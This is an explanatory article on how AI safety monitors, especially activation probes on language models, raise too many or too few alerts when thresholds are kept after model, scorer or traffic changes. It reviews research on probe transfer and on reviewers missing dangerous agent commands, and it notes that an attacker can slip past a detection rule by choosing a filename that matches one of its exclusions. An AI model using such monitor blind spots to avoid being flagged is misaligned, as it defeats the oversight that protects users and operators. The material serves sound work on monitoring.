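# Stale baselines in AI monitoring: what happens when alert thresholds outlive the system they were set for

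## Monitors, baselines and thresholds

An AI monitor is a system that scores an AI system's inputs, outputs, internal states or usage and raises an alert on some of them. Companies that offer large language models use monitors to catch users who want help with a cyberattack or a weapon, and prompts that try to get a model past its safety training (jailbreaks). Some also monitor their own AI agents. Most of these monitors depend on a threshold, the lowest score that triggers an alert. Engineers choose the threshold by measuring how the monitor behaves on one model, with one scoring method and one stream of traffic. This measurement is the baseline, and it becomes stale if the model, scoring method or traffic changes and the threshold does not. The monitor then keeps running, but it may flag a very different share of cases than its operators expect.

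### From score to alert

The score can come from a second language model that judges each conversation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate that using a comparably capable model to check every interaction could double the cost of running the service. They study a cheaper alternative, the activation probe, which is a small classifier that reads the internal states a language model already computes while processing a prompt. Their findings informed the probes that Google uses to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in user-facing versions of Gemini, its main language model. If the probe gives a prompt a score above the threshold, the system can step in before the model continues with its answer.

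A raw score means little until someone has seen what scores ordinary cases get. Measurements of normal behaviour, against which a team sets a threshold or judges a change, are the baseline. The stored examples that supply those measurements, usually harmless ones, are the reference set. The usual recipe is short. A team decides what share of harmless cases it can afford to flag, runs the reference set through the monitor, sorts the scores, and puts the threshold where only that share of the examples lies above it. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write this as a quantile: for a target rate α, the threshold is the (1 − α) quantile of the harmless scores, so a 1% target means the 99th percentile. (Their vocabulary differs slightly. They call these harmless examples calibration data, and keep "reference data" for the examples that shape the score itself, such as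 those from which a probe learns.)

When the target false-positive rate is strict, only a few examples determine the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds for activation probes at a 1% false-positive rate. With 1,000 harmless prompts, the threshold sat near the tenth-highest score, and with 5,000 it sat near the fiftieth. Lower scores could change without affecting the threshold as long as they stayed below it, but a few unusual prompts with high scores could shift it.

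Kramár and colleagues pick the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of false alarms and misses on validation data, rather than starting from a target rate. They give the most weight to false alarms on material unrelated to cyberattacks. Their threshold still depends on one set of measured scores, so it is exposed to the same problem.

A hypothetical service has 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a monitor reads all of them. The operators have set the threshold to flag 1% of the harmless conversations, or about 10,000 false alerts a day. In a real service, the operators wouldn't know that 1,000 conversations were harmful. They would see only the alerts and have to guess the other numbers.

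That 1% is the monitor's false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags. Its detection rate (also called the true-positive rate, or recall) is the share of harmful cases that it flags. The pair of rates at the current threshold is the operating point. Lowering the threshold raises both rates or leaves them unchanged, so operators who want more detection have to accept more false alarms. How many more depends on how well the scores separate harmful cases from harmless ones.

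Researchers often summarize that separation in a single number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. AUROC uses no threshold, which limits its usefulness to an operator. As Shire and Kim note, an update that adds the same amount to every score leaves AUROC unchanged but can push many harmless prompts over the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues found that, even without an update, some detectors with a high AUROC caught few of the prompts from certain jailbreak families once the threshold was strict enough for practical use.

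A person or another system then has to handle the alerts. Kramár and colleagues describe a cascade with two thresholds on the probe's score. Prompts at or below the lower one pass, prompts at or above the upper one count as attacks, and a language model judges those in between. In their tests, the cascade could call on the language model for fewer than 10% of prompts and still miss fewer attacks than the language model did alone. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) gives the example of a single score that triggers several responses: the system blocks at a threshold with a 0.1% false-positive rate, alerts at 1% and escalates at 10%. Often a person handles the final step. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents assigns each suspicious interaction a category and a severity and alerts teams who investigate, according to the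 trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand. All of these arrangements depend on the number of alerts being roughly what the designers expected. If it rises tenfold, a review team that can handle 10,000 alerts a day cannot keep up, and a cascade that sends ten times as many prompts to the language model loses its savings in compute.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

The word "calibration" causes confusion because engineers use it for two different jobs. One is setting a threshold to give a chosen rate, such as a false-positive rate of 1%. The other is making scores behave as probabilities, so that about 80% of messages scored 0.8 really are harmful. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) uses the word in the probability sense. It announces a new content-checking model whose scores "more accurately represent the probability" that content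 breaks a policy.

A monitor's false-positive rate can change when the model behind it is replaced, even if both models' scores are accurate probabilities. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 messages are harmful. The older model gives a score of 0.5 to 200 messages, including all 100 harmful ones, and 0 to the rest. The newer model gives 0.8 to 125 messages, again including all 100 harmful ones, and 0 to the rest. In both models, each score equals the share of messages with that score that are harmful. But a threshold of 0.5 flags 100 of the 900 harmless messages under the older model (about 11%) and only 25 under the newer one (about 3%). The drop is welcome, but an operator who still relies on the older model's false-positive rate will be wrong by a factor of four.

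Berlin, who works on AI security at Cisco, argues that security teams need the first kind of calibration because the false-positive rate depends only on harmless cases, which are plentiful and fairly easy to sample. Attacks are rare, and new ones are hard to list and label in advance, so any estimate that depends on how many attacks there are is much less reliable.

From here on, recalibration means setting the threshold again from fresh measurements so that it gives the intended rate. Revalidation means measuring whether the existing monitor and threshold still perform as intended after a change. If they do, the team can leave the threshold alone.

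### What can change under a fixed threshold

The configuration is the full setup the team used to measure the baseline: the monitored model, the scoring model, the prompts and formats, the tools, and the traffic. Three parts of it need separate attention because different people change them for different reasons.

Companies routinely change the models they monitor. They may quantize a model (store its weights at lower precision) to make it cheaper to run, or fine-tune it on customer-service transcripts so that it answers in the house style. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, points out that the activation probe usually stays frozen through these changes, although it was trained on the internal states of one checkpoint (a saved version of the weights). The harm depends heavily on the kind of update. A monitor that reads only text is easier to carry over between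 models. An update may also change the model's input. Between two releases of Meta's Llama 3 model that Shire and Kim compared, the default format gained an extra block of system text, so the model's weights and input changed together. Shire and Kim do not try to separate the two effects.

The scoring model can change without the operator doing anything. Suppose a discussion forum sends every post to OpenAI's moderation service and puts those with a violence score above 0.8 in a queue for its volunteers. The forum's staff chose 0.8 after looking at a few weeks of posts. OpenAI says in its developer guide that it plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, so custom rules based on the scores "may need recalibration over time". In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI promised much more consistent scores across future models, which may well reduce the problem, but the guide leaves checking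 to the customer.

A change in users can raise the scores of harmless conversations even when the model and the monitor stay the same. For example, a coding assistant might serve mostly web developers until a security firm buys accounts for its whole staff. The new users regularly ask about exploits for legitimate reasons, and Kramár and colleagues stress how closely harmful prompts in this field resemble common defensive ones. A threshold can also be mismatched to its traffic from the first day, if a team sets it on a tidy public collection of instructions and then deploys the system to real users. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this and found that such thresholds frequently miss their target rate.

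### Stale baselines and model drift

A baseline or threshold is stale when the configuration it was set for has changed so much that it no longer gives the error rates the team intended. Duan uses the word more narrowly, with criteria based on ranking. Under those criteria, a probe is stale if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or is below 0.70 after the update. A probe that meets neither criterion can still have a stale threshold.

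A stale threshold can make a monitor over-alert, flagging far more cases than intended, or under-alert, flagging far fewer. In Shire and Kim's terms, an over-alerting guardrail "fails closed" and an under-alerting one "fails open". Their cutoffs are a false-positive rate that has at least doubled or has fallen to half or less.

A stale baseline differs from what engineers call "model drift". In drift, the monitored system gets worse at its job, typically because the world has changed since its training data was collected. With a stale baseline, the monitored system may be working well, or even better than before. The fault is in the monitor, whose reference point describes a configuration that no longer exists.

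Drift in the traffic can make a monitor's baseline stale. *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019), a survey of anomaly detection (the search for cases that depart from a normal profile), explains that when a data stream drifts, a model trained on old data no longer matches the new data and may produce more false positives. The survey also observes that engineers use old data both to fit the model and to draw the boundary around what counts as normal. Retraining the model is therefore not enough if the old boundary stays in place.

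### The origin of the idea

The warning is older than language-model monitors. It comes from *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor of technical debt in 1992 to describe how moving quickly in software creates extra work later. The paper applies it to machine learning, where a system is often easy to build but hard to maintain.

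In a short passage headed "Fixed Thresholds in Dynamic Systems", Sculley and colleagues discuss decisions such as whether to mark an email as spam or show an advertisement. Engineers often set the threshold for such decisions by hand, choosing one that gives a good trade-off between, say, precision (the share of flagged cases that really are positive) and recall. If the model then updates on new data, Sculley and colleagues write, "the old manually set threshold may be invalid". They add that updating many thresholds by hand across many models is slow and brittle, and suggest learning them from a simple evaluation on held-out data instead. They base this advice on experience and give no measurements.

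Sculley and colleagues also observe that a system that uses another model's output tends to adapt to that model's faults. If somebody then quietly corrects the faults, the system performs worse, so even improvements can do damage downstream. This applies to monitors too, because a threshold on a score is a very simple system of this kind.

Later work warned that a threshold can also go stale when the incoming data changes. *Hidden Technical Debts for Fair Machine Learning in Financial Services* (2021) considers a lender that uses a threshold to predict which applicants will default. If the model is updated, or if new applicants differ from those in the development data, a threshold that once kept the lender's decisions within a fairness constraint may no longer do so.

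### Why the fault is silent

A stale threshold produces no error message, because the monitor still computes scores, compares them with the threshold and raises alerts, some of which are correct. According to Shire and Kim, whether the false positive rate has risen or fallen after an update, the deployer is still running a control and believes it flags 1% of harmless prompts.

Over-alerting visibly lengthens the review queue, although the staff of the invented service could easily attribute a busy week to a wave of attacks. Under-alerting is worse because a short queue looks like good news. Sculley and colleagues suggest that systems that act on predictions should generally be checked by comparing the distribution of predicted labels with that of observed labels. This is easy for advertisements, where clicks provide the observed labels. It is harder for a monitor because reviewers mostly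 look at what it has flagged. A harmful conversation that scores below the threshold usually receives no label, so the detection rate can fall a long way before any figure on the operators' screens reflects it.

Another reason is that many systems store the threshold as just a number in a settings file. Sculley and colleagues list this habit among their warning signs of bad design. They recommend storing a parameter with a note of whether it is a decision threshold, and a prediction with some information about the model that produced it. An engineer who finds only "0.8" two years later cannot tell which model, scores or users it was set for.

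## How a fixed threshold changes its meaning

A threshold is a fixed number on the monitor's scale, but the share of harmless cases that score above it can change as their scores shift. In the hypothetical service with 1,000,000 conversations a day, that share was 1% when the operators chose the threshold. A few assumptions about the scores are enough to calculate the share after a change.

### The arithmetic of a shift

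Suppose the harmless scores roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s, which measures how widely they spread around the mean. The false-positive rate at a threshold T is then:

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ((T − m) / s)

The expression (T − m) / s is the distance from the average harmless score to the threshold, in standard deviations. Φ gives the share of a bell curve below that point, so 1 − Φ is the share above it. For 1% of harmless scores to fall above the threshold, the distance has to be 2.326 standard deviations. The same formula gives the detection rate when m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the harmful scores.

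Suppose harmless scores have a mean of 0, harmful scores have a mean of 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is 2.326, a little below the harmful mean, so the monitor catches about 750 of the day's 1,000 harmful conversations. It also raises about 10,000 false alerts.

Then an update adds 0.5 to every score. The threshold is now 1.826 standard deviations above the average harmless score, and the false-positive rate is 3.4%. If the update subtracts 0.5 instead, the rate is 0.24%. If the harmless scores keep their original mean but spread 20% more widely, perhaps because users have started to ask about more varied subjects, the monitor flags 2.6% of them.

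| Change in the scores | False alerts a day | Harmful conversations caught | Share of alerts that are correct | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,990 | 750 | 7.0% | 0.983 |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 33,900 | 880 | 2.5% | 0.983 |
| All scores fall by 0.5 | 2,350 | 569 | 19.5% | 0.983 |
| Harmless scores spread 20% more widely | 26,200 | 750 | 2.8% | 0.973 |

Real updates seem to change both the mean and the spread. Shire and Kim took the harmless scores from before each of nine updates, shifted and stretched them to match the mean and spread after the update, and counted how many crossed the old threshold. In 57 of 63 comparisons, the result was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in the false-positive rate. When they matched only the mean, they got that close in 46. The calculation was less accurate in the 22 comparisons where the rate had clearly changed, getting that close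 in 17, or in 9 with the mean alone. It needs scores from after the update, so it can explain a change but cannot forecast one.

### Why AUROC misses a moved threshold

In the example, the average harmful score is 3 above the average harmless one, and the difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one has a standard deviation of √2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, which is Φ(3/√2), or about 0.983. Adding 0.5 to every score doesn't change these differences, so a team that checks only AUROC after the update will see 0.983 whether the monitor raises 2,350 false alerts a day or 33,900.

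The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. When all the scores shift together while the threshold stays fixed, the monitor moves to a different point on the same curve.

Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, demonstrated the effect on artificial scores. A uniform shift in the scores left AUROC unchanged, but accuracy at the old threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550, close to chance. After a large shift, choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. Weakening the signal that separated the two classes lowered AUROC by up to 0.13, and a new threshold then recovered only 17% to 37% of the lost accuracy. Because the scores were artificial, the results don't show how often either problem occurs in practice.

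If the signal in the service weakened so that the average harmful score fell from 3 to 2 while the harmless scores stayed the same, the monitor would still raise about 10,000 false alerts. But it would catch only 372 harmful conversations, and AUROC would drop to 0.921. Resetting the threshold wouldn't help, because it already gives the intended 1% false positive rate. AUROC is therefore a reasonable check on whether the monitor can still tell harmful conversations from harmless ones, but not on whether the threshold is in the right place.

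The same gap appears with real detectors. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers fitted a detector and a threshold on each of 20 subject domains, then tried each pair on the other 19. Average AUROC was nearly as high across domains (0.943) as within them (0.952). But a threshold set for 5% false positives gave a median rate of 7% on other domains, and at least 26% in the worst twentieth of cases. Average accuracy also gave little sign of these high rates, falling only from 0.903 to 0.880.

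Researchers who distrust AUROC often report the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate instead. This is closer to what an operator needs, but it can miss a shift for a similar reason. After an update, a researcher normally computes the detection rate at 1% false positives by picking a new threshold that gives 1% on the new scores. After the downward shift in the example, the detection rate computed this way would still be 75%, while the monitor with its old threshold catches 57%. Shire and Kim point out that Duan's study of model updates recorded detection at 1% and 5% false positives, but not the false-positive rate that the old threshold produced.

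### Strict targets and small shifts

At a 1% target, a shift of about a quarter of a standard deviation doubles or halves the false-positive rate, depending on the direction. Stricter targets are more sensitive because a bell curve thins out faster further into its tail.

In Berlin's example, a single score has three thresholds, set to escalate 10% of harmless cases, alert on 1% and block 0.1%. If the harmless scores follow a bell curve and rise by half a standard deviation, the escalation rate roughly doubles to about 22%, the alert rate more than triples to 3.4%, and the block rate nearly quintuples to 0.48%. If the scores fall by the same amount, the block rate drops to a sixth of its original level and the escalation rate to a little over a third.

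The order reverses in absolute numbers. Across the service's 999,000 harmless conversations, the upward shift would add about 117,000 escalations but only 3,800 blocks. Which is worse depends on the consequences of each response. An extra escalation may hardly matter if it only triggers an automatic check that uses few resources, whereas each extra block stops somebody's legitimate work.

The evidence from real probes is mixed on whether a looser target helps. Shire and Kim found that the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved in 11 of 18 comparisons at a 1% target, but in only 6 at 5%. To allow for chance, they also tested whether the old threshold missed its target by more after the update than it had before the update when they redrew the prompts used to set it. By that standard, they detected damage in 2 of 7 model pairs at 1% and in 6 of 7 at 5%. A threshold set for 5% varies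 less from draw to draw, which makes a miss easier to detect, but they found that this does not fully explain the difference and say they do not know what does. A looser target made large proportional changes less common, but it does not protect against a stale threshold.

### Where the normal curve misleads

Scores often have heavy tails, meaning more extreme values than a bell curve with the same mean and spread. An operator who assumes a bell curve and sets the threshold 2.326 standard deviations above the mean expects to flag 1% of harmless cases, but the actual rate can be wrong from the start. If the scores follow a Laplace distribution, a common heavy-tailed shape, that threshold flags about 1.9%. Setting the threshold by counting real scores, as in the usual recipe, avoids this error.

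Heavy tails also change the effect of a shift. With Laplace scores, an upward shift of half a standard deviation roughly doubles the false-positive rate whether the target was 10%, 1% or 0.1%. The greater sensitivity of strict targets therefore comes partly from the normal distribution, and a monitor with heavy-tailed scores may show little of it.

In 8 of the 9 comparisons in Shire and Kim's first phase, the top 1% of harmless scores began further out than it would on a bell curve. When they artificially moved scores up or down, the rate they calculated from the mean and spread was within a factor of 1.5 of the measured rate in only 66% of cases, and every miss followed a downward shift. They suspected heavy tails, but the misses were no worse where the tails were heavier. That comparison was weak because a rate close to zero is hard to measure, and the cause is still unknown.

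Detection rates can change more sharply when attack scores are bunched together. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a detector on a family of jailbreaks that share a template and differ mostly in the string of characters at the end. With Llama 2 as the monitored model, the detector had an AUROC of 0.942 on this family. Two bell curves of equal spread with that AUROC would imply a detection rate of about 73% at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, but the actual rate was 11.4%. At a false-positive rate of 7.6%, detection was 100%. About 89% of the attacks had scores in a narrow band just below the stricter threshold, so a small shift in scores could take detection of this family from about 11% to 100%, or back.

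Some monitors' scores cluster at 0 or 1, and a language model asked for a rating may use only a few round values, so the formula is of little use in these cases. Suppose that 1% of harmless conversations get a rating of 0.8 or more and another 3% get exactly 0.7. With the threshold at 0.8, small changes in the model's behaviour have no effect on the false-positive rate until the model starts to rate the second group 0.8, when the rate jumps from 1% to 4%. There may also be no usable threshold. Under the rule that Shire and Kim use, if more than 1% of harmless prompts tie for the highest score, the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate is infinite and the monitor flags nothing.

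### Why under-alerting looks like success

Whether an alert sent to reviewers is likely to be correct depends heavily on how rare harmful cases are. If the service's monitor caught all 1,000 harmful conversations but also flagged 1% of the harmless ones, only about 9% of its alerts would be correct. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* makes this argument about systems that watch computer networks for intruders. It finds that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is what limits their performance.

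The quickest way to make alerts more trustworthy is to raise fewer false ones, and a downward shift in the scores does that by accident. In the example, the daily total falls from about 10,700 alerts to 2,900, and the share that are correct rises from 7% to 19%. Reviewers now have time to read each case properly, but the number of harmful conversations the monitor misses rises from 250 to 431.

If the scores fall further, by one standard deviation, the service gets about 810 alerts a day and 46% of them are correct, but the monitor misses 628 of the 1,000 harmful conversations. A manager who judges the monitor by workload and the share of correct alerts would conclude that the update had greatly improved it.

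The operators' one clue is that confirmed harmful cases and false alerts have both fallen. Confirmed cases are down from 750 a day to 569, and false alerts are down by three quarters from about 10,000. Fewer attempts at harm could explain the first drop but would leave false alerts about the same. The stale threshold is therefore a likelier explanation, although a change in the harmless traffic could be adding to the effect.

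### Alert fatigue

When a monitor over-alerts, it flags more of the harmful cases, but reviewers may find fewer of them. After the upward shift, the service raises about 34,700 alerts a day for a team that had been reading 10,700. If the team keeps reading 10,700 a day, in no particular order, it gets through 31% of the alerts and finds about 270 of the 880 harmful conversations that the monitor flagged. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, uses the share of alerts that nobody decides on as one measure of alert fatigue. Here that share would be 69%.

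If the reviewers read the highest scores first, they still find about 750, because a uniform shift doesn't change the order of the cases. A team with a ranked queue and fixed working hours in effect sets a new threshold every day. But it will read the same number of alerts even on a day when attacks triple.

This calculation assumes that reviewers stay equally careful. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested that assumption in medicine in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They studied 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City from 2010 to mid-2013, using records that included almost 1.3 million on-screen reminders about recommended care such as vaccinations. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point increase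 in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference.

Researchers disagree about why people ignore alerts. They may be overloaded, without enough time to sort useful alerts from useless ones, or they may gradually become desensitized to an alert they see repeatedly. Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders and found no gradual decline in responses. They also cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, and a systematic review that found no link between the volume of alerts and the share that clinicians override. Their study is observational, and they used repetition as a stand-in for uselessness because they could not judge more than a million alerts by hand. Still, if overload is the main cause,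 a stale threshold could do harm on the first day it produces extra alerts, before anyone has had time to get used to them.

Evidence from people who supervise AI systems is thinner. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask for the user's approval by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a 97% approval rate. Most of the commands were probably safe, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. In a more informative test, which used dangerous commands, Anthropic's testers caught 143 of 1,053, according to Hyrax, a website for software developers. They blocked roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used the results to argue for its own automatic alternative, and frequent permission requests are a more extreme condition than a review queue,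 but the decline within a session is still large.

People who receive too many false alerts also try to stop them. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks on computers. When a rule is too noisy, its maintainers often add an exclusion, an exception for a harmless program that keeps triggering it. They added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, and an estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force three years later. An attacker with no special privileges could satisfy 64% of the exclusions based on a file's path, and so avoid an alert, by choosing the right filename. The study doesn't cover how individual companies use the rules, but they have the same incentive to let exclusions accumulate, because adding one solves an immediate problem and removing one requires somebody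 to remember why it was there.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran hold that a rule that fires too often is worse than one that fires rarely, because analysts cannot keep paying attention to noise. In the example, whether this is true depends on how the team works. If the queue is unsorted, reviewers find 270 harmful cases with over-alerting and 569 with under-alerting. If the queue is sorted and their attention stays steady, they find 750 with over-alerting.

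Reducing over-alerting can also cause under-alerting later. Suppose the service's operators respond to the extra false alerts by raising the threshold by 0.5, which brings false alerts back to 10,000. Some months later, another update returns the scores to their original level. The operators have no reason to revisit a fix that worked, so the threshold stays high and the monitor catches 569 harmful conversations a day instead of 750.

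## When the monitored model is updated

An activation probe scores a model's internal states, so an update can change its score for the same prompt. A monitor that reads only the prompt's text would score it as before. Two preprints from 2026 measured how updates affect probes. Duan looked mainly at whether probes still ranked harmful cases above harmless ones, while Shire and Kim looked at how many cases crossed the old threshold. The results differ so much that a team that read only one paper could easily overlook an update that matters.

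### Why a probe belongs to one checkpoint

At each layer, a language model turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries, and it helps to picture it as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Training a linear probe means finding a direction in that space along which harmful prompts tend to lie further out than harmless ones. The score is then:

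score = w · x + b

Here x is the model's internal state, w holds one weight for each entry of x, and b is a constant. Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that only movement along w changes the score, so the state can move any distance at right angles to w without affecting it.

Fine-tuning changes the weights that produce x, and nothing in the training process keeps w · x the same. Bakker and Louizos (2026) explain in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* that a new model may need fresh labelled data and a new probe, because a probe's rule is written in one model's coordinates. Ponkshe et al. (2026), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, studied five open models and found safety entangled with the components that models use for learning in general. If that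 is right, even training on an unrelated subject, such as writing better customer-service emails, could disturb a probe for harmful requests.

If the update moves every prompt the same distance along w, the monitor still ranks prompts in the same order, but its threshold is stale. The ranking also gets worse if the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts turns away from w.

A probe can still work after the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts has turned a fair amount. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, which are trained only to predict text, and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. These were the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model made by distillation, which here means fine-tuning on text that a stronger model wrote. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17° to 35°, but AUROC changed by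 only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main set of prompts. If the two groups of prompts formed round clouds of equal size, a 30° turn would leave the probe with cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between them. The probes kept 88% to 98% on the distilled models, which suggests that part of the turn was at right angles to the probe's weight vector, w.

Tsatsos concludes that developers can reuse such probes, at least in these model families. However, the alerts were less steady than the ranking. At their default threshold, which Tsatsos did not set for any target rate, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of a set of benign prompts that sound harmful, and 38% to 68% on the distilled models.

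### Which updates damage the ranking

Duan tested probes on two open chat models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. The four monitors covered harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and refusal. The refusal monitor separated requests that a model should refuse from safe ones that resemble them. Each probe read one layer of the model at the last token of the prompt.

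The twelve updates were five methods of quantization, which stores weights at lower precision, and seven kinds of fine-tuning. Most of the fine-tuning used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. QLoRA does the same on top of a quantized model. Duan trained probes at six layers of each original model, five times per layer on different samples of the data, and then froze the probes. Each combination of model, monitor, update, layer and training sample is a "cell". Duan completed 2,520 of the 2,880 planned cells, and the rest needed quantized versions of Gemma that nobody had published.

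| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (five methods) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on method | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, adapter kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, adapter merged into the model | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Duan's explanation is that quantization is designed to preserve a model's outputs and seems to largely preserve its internal states too, whereas fine-tuning has no such constraint. A control experiment by Shire and Kim fits this explanation and suggests that small numerical differences do little harm to a probe. They ran identical model weights on two types of graphics chip. The internal states differed slightly at 16 of 17 layers, but the probe's false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value.

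Almost exactly the same cells failed in the two LoRA rows, which use the same adapters, loaded alongside the model in one row and merged into its weights in the other. The damage therefore comes from what the model learned and hardly depends on how the adapter is served.

The QLoRA row is harder to interpret. Duan attributes its higher figure to training on a quantized base, but some of the difference may come from the data, because the QLoRA adapter was trained only on safety data, while the LoRA figure averages over adapters for general instructions, safety and privacy. The evidence is also narrower than the number of cells suggests, since all 1,680 fine-tuned cells come from eight adapters, four for each model. The sharp contrast with quantization holds in both models, but the exact percentages could change considerably with other training data.

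Some monitors were much more fragile than others. Across all the updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cells for the privacy monitor, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. Duan suggests that personal information is a fine surface detail of the text, which training can easily displace. The privacy adapters also retrained how the models handle personal information. Such retraining cannot fully explain the difference, because the safety adapters retrained the models' refusals and the refusal probes barely degraded.

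The order of the monitors changes with the measure. When Duan chose a new threshold after each update to give 1% false positives, the high-stakes monitor had the largest median fall in detection, at 12 percentage points. The harmful-request monitor lost 10 and the privacy monitor only 7. (The high-stakes prompts are synthetic, so their figures say little about real traffic.)

### Moved or erased

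A probe may fail after an update because the model no longer represents the property or now represents it in a different direction. Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cells and recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC, so in most cases the model still represented the property, but in a different direction.

Shire and Kim also retrained their probes and found a median gain in AUROC of 0.002 over the frozen ones. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fitted probes to distinguish true statements from false ones in successive versions of OLMo 3, an open model whose developers publish checkpoints from every stage of training. The probes made fewer errors on the finished chat and reasoning models than on the base model, regardless of the number of labelled examples.

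The last position in the prompt, where a model starts to form its answer, is an exception. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether probes could read the authorship of a text from a model's internal states. It trained and tested each probe on the same version of a model, so no probe was carried over from an earlier version. At the last position, the probes still worked after the model's later training, but in four of six model families they worked less well on at least one collection of texts. Some information may therefore be lost there, and a retrained probe would not recover it.

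### A frozen threshold across public releases

Shire and Kim tested probes across updates that developers had released. They trained each probe on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the older model. Then they ran the newer model with the same probe and threshold. To reduce the effect of chance, they trained five versions of each probe and redrew the harmless prompts 1,000 times.

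The first phase covered seven updates. Six turned a base model into its chat version, and the seventh replaced the Llama 3 base model with Llama 3.1. The researchers tested two updates on a second dataset as well, for a total of nine comparisons. For the second phase, they fixed the rule for choosing updates before they had any scores. The rule selected nine updates, all but one of them to models already past the base stage. Four were new versions of chat models, and five were successive training steps in two open projects, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3.

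The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine comparisons in the first phase and in two of nine in the second. In one second-phase comparison, it fell to about a twentieth. The table shows eight of the 18 comparisons.

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First phase* | | | |
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 0.396 → 0.791 | 0.917 → 0.911 |
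| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 0.413 → 0.681 | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 8B, base models | 3.2 | 0.420 → 0.570 | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 0.371 → 0.427 | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| *Second phase* | | | |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 0.710 → 0.898 | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 8B, chat models | 2.3 | 0.773 → 0.839 | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Phi-3 to Phi-3.5 mini, chat models | 1.2 | 0.732 → 0.741 | 0.978 → 0.977 |
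| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 0.738 → 0.365 | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio of 17.4 is slightly higher than those two figures imply because it is an average over the redraws. In the hypothetical service with 1,000,000 conversations a day, false alerts would rise from about 10,000 to 151,000. The monitor would also flag 791 of the 1,000 harmful conversations instead of 396, but reviewers would have to find them among the false alerts. Detection rose in all ten comparisons where the monitor over-alerted.

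In the last row, the same operators would see false alerts drop to roughly 550 a day, while the monitor caught 365 harmful conversations instead of 738. Both updates came from Mistral, and each lowered AUROC by about half a percentage point. No change in AUROC across the 18 comparisons exceeded the 0.0058 in the first row.

The count of eight out of nine is less certain than it appears. Shire and Kim chose the twofold cutoff after they had seen some of the first phase's scores, and four of the ten over-alerting comparisons have ratios just above it, between 2.1 and 2.4. Across the redraws, those ratios fell on both sides of 2. The large rises for Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 are well above the cutoff.

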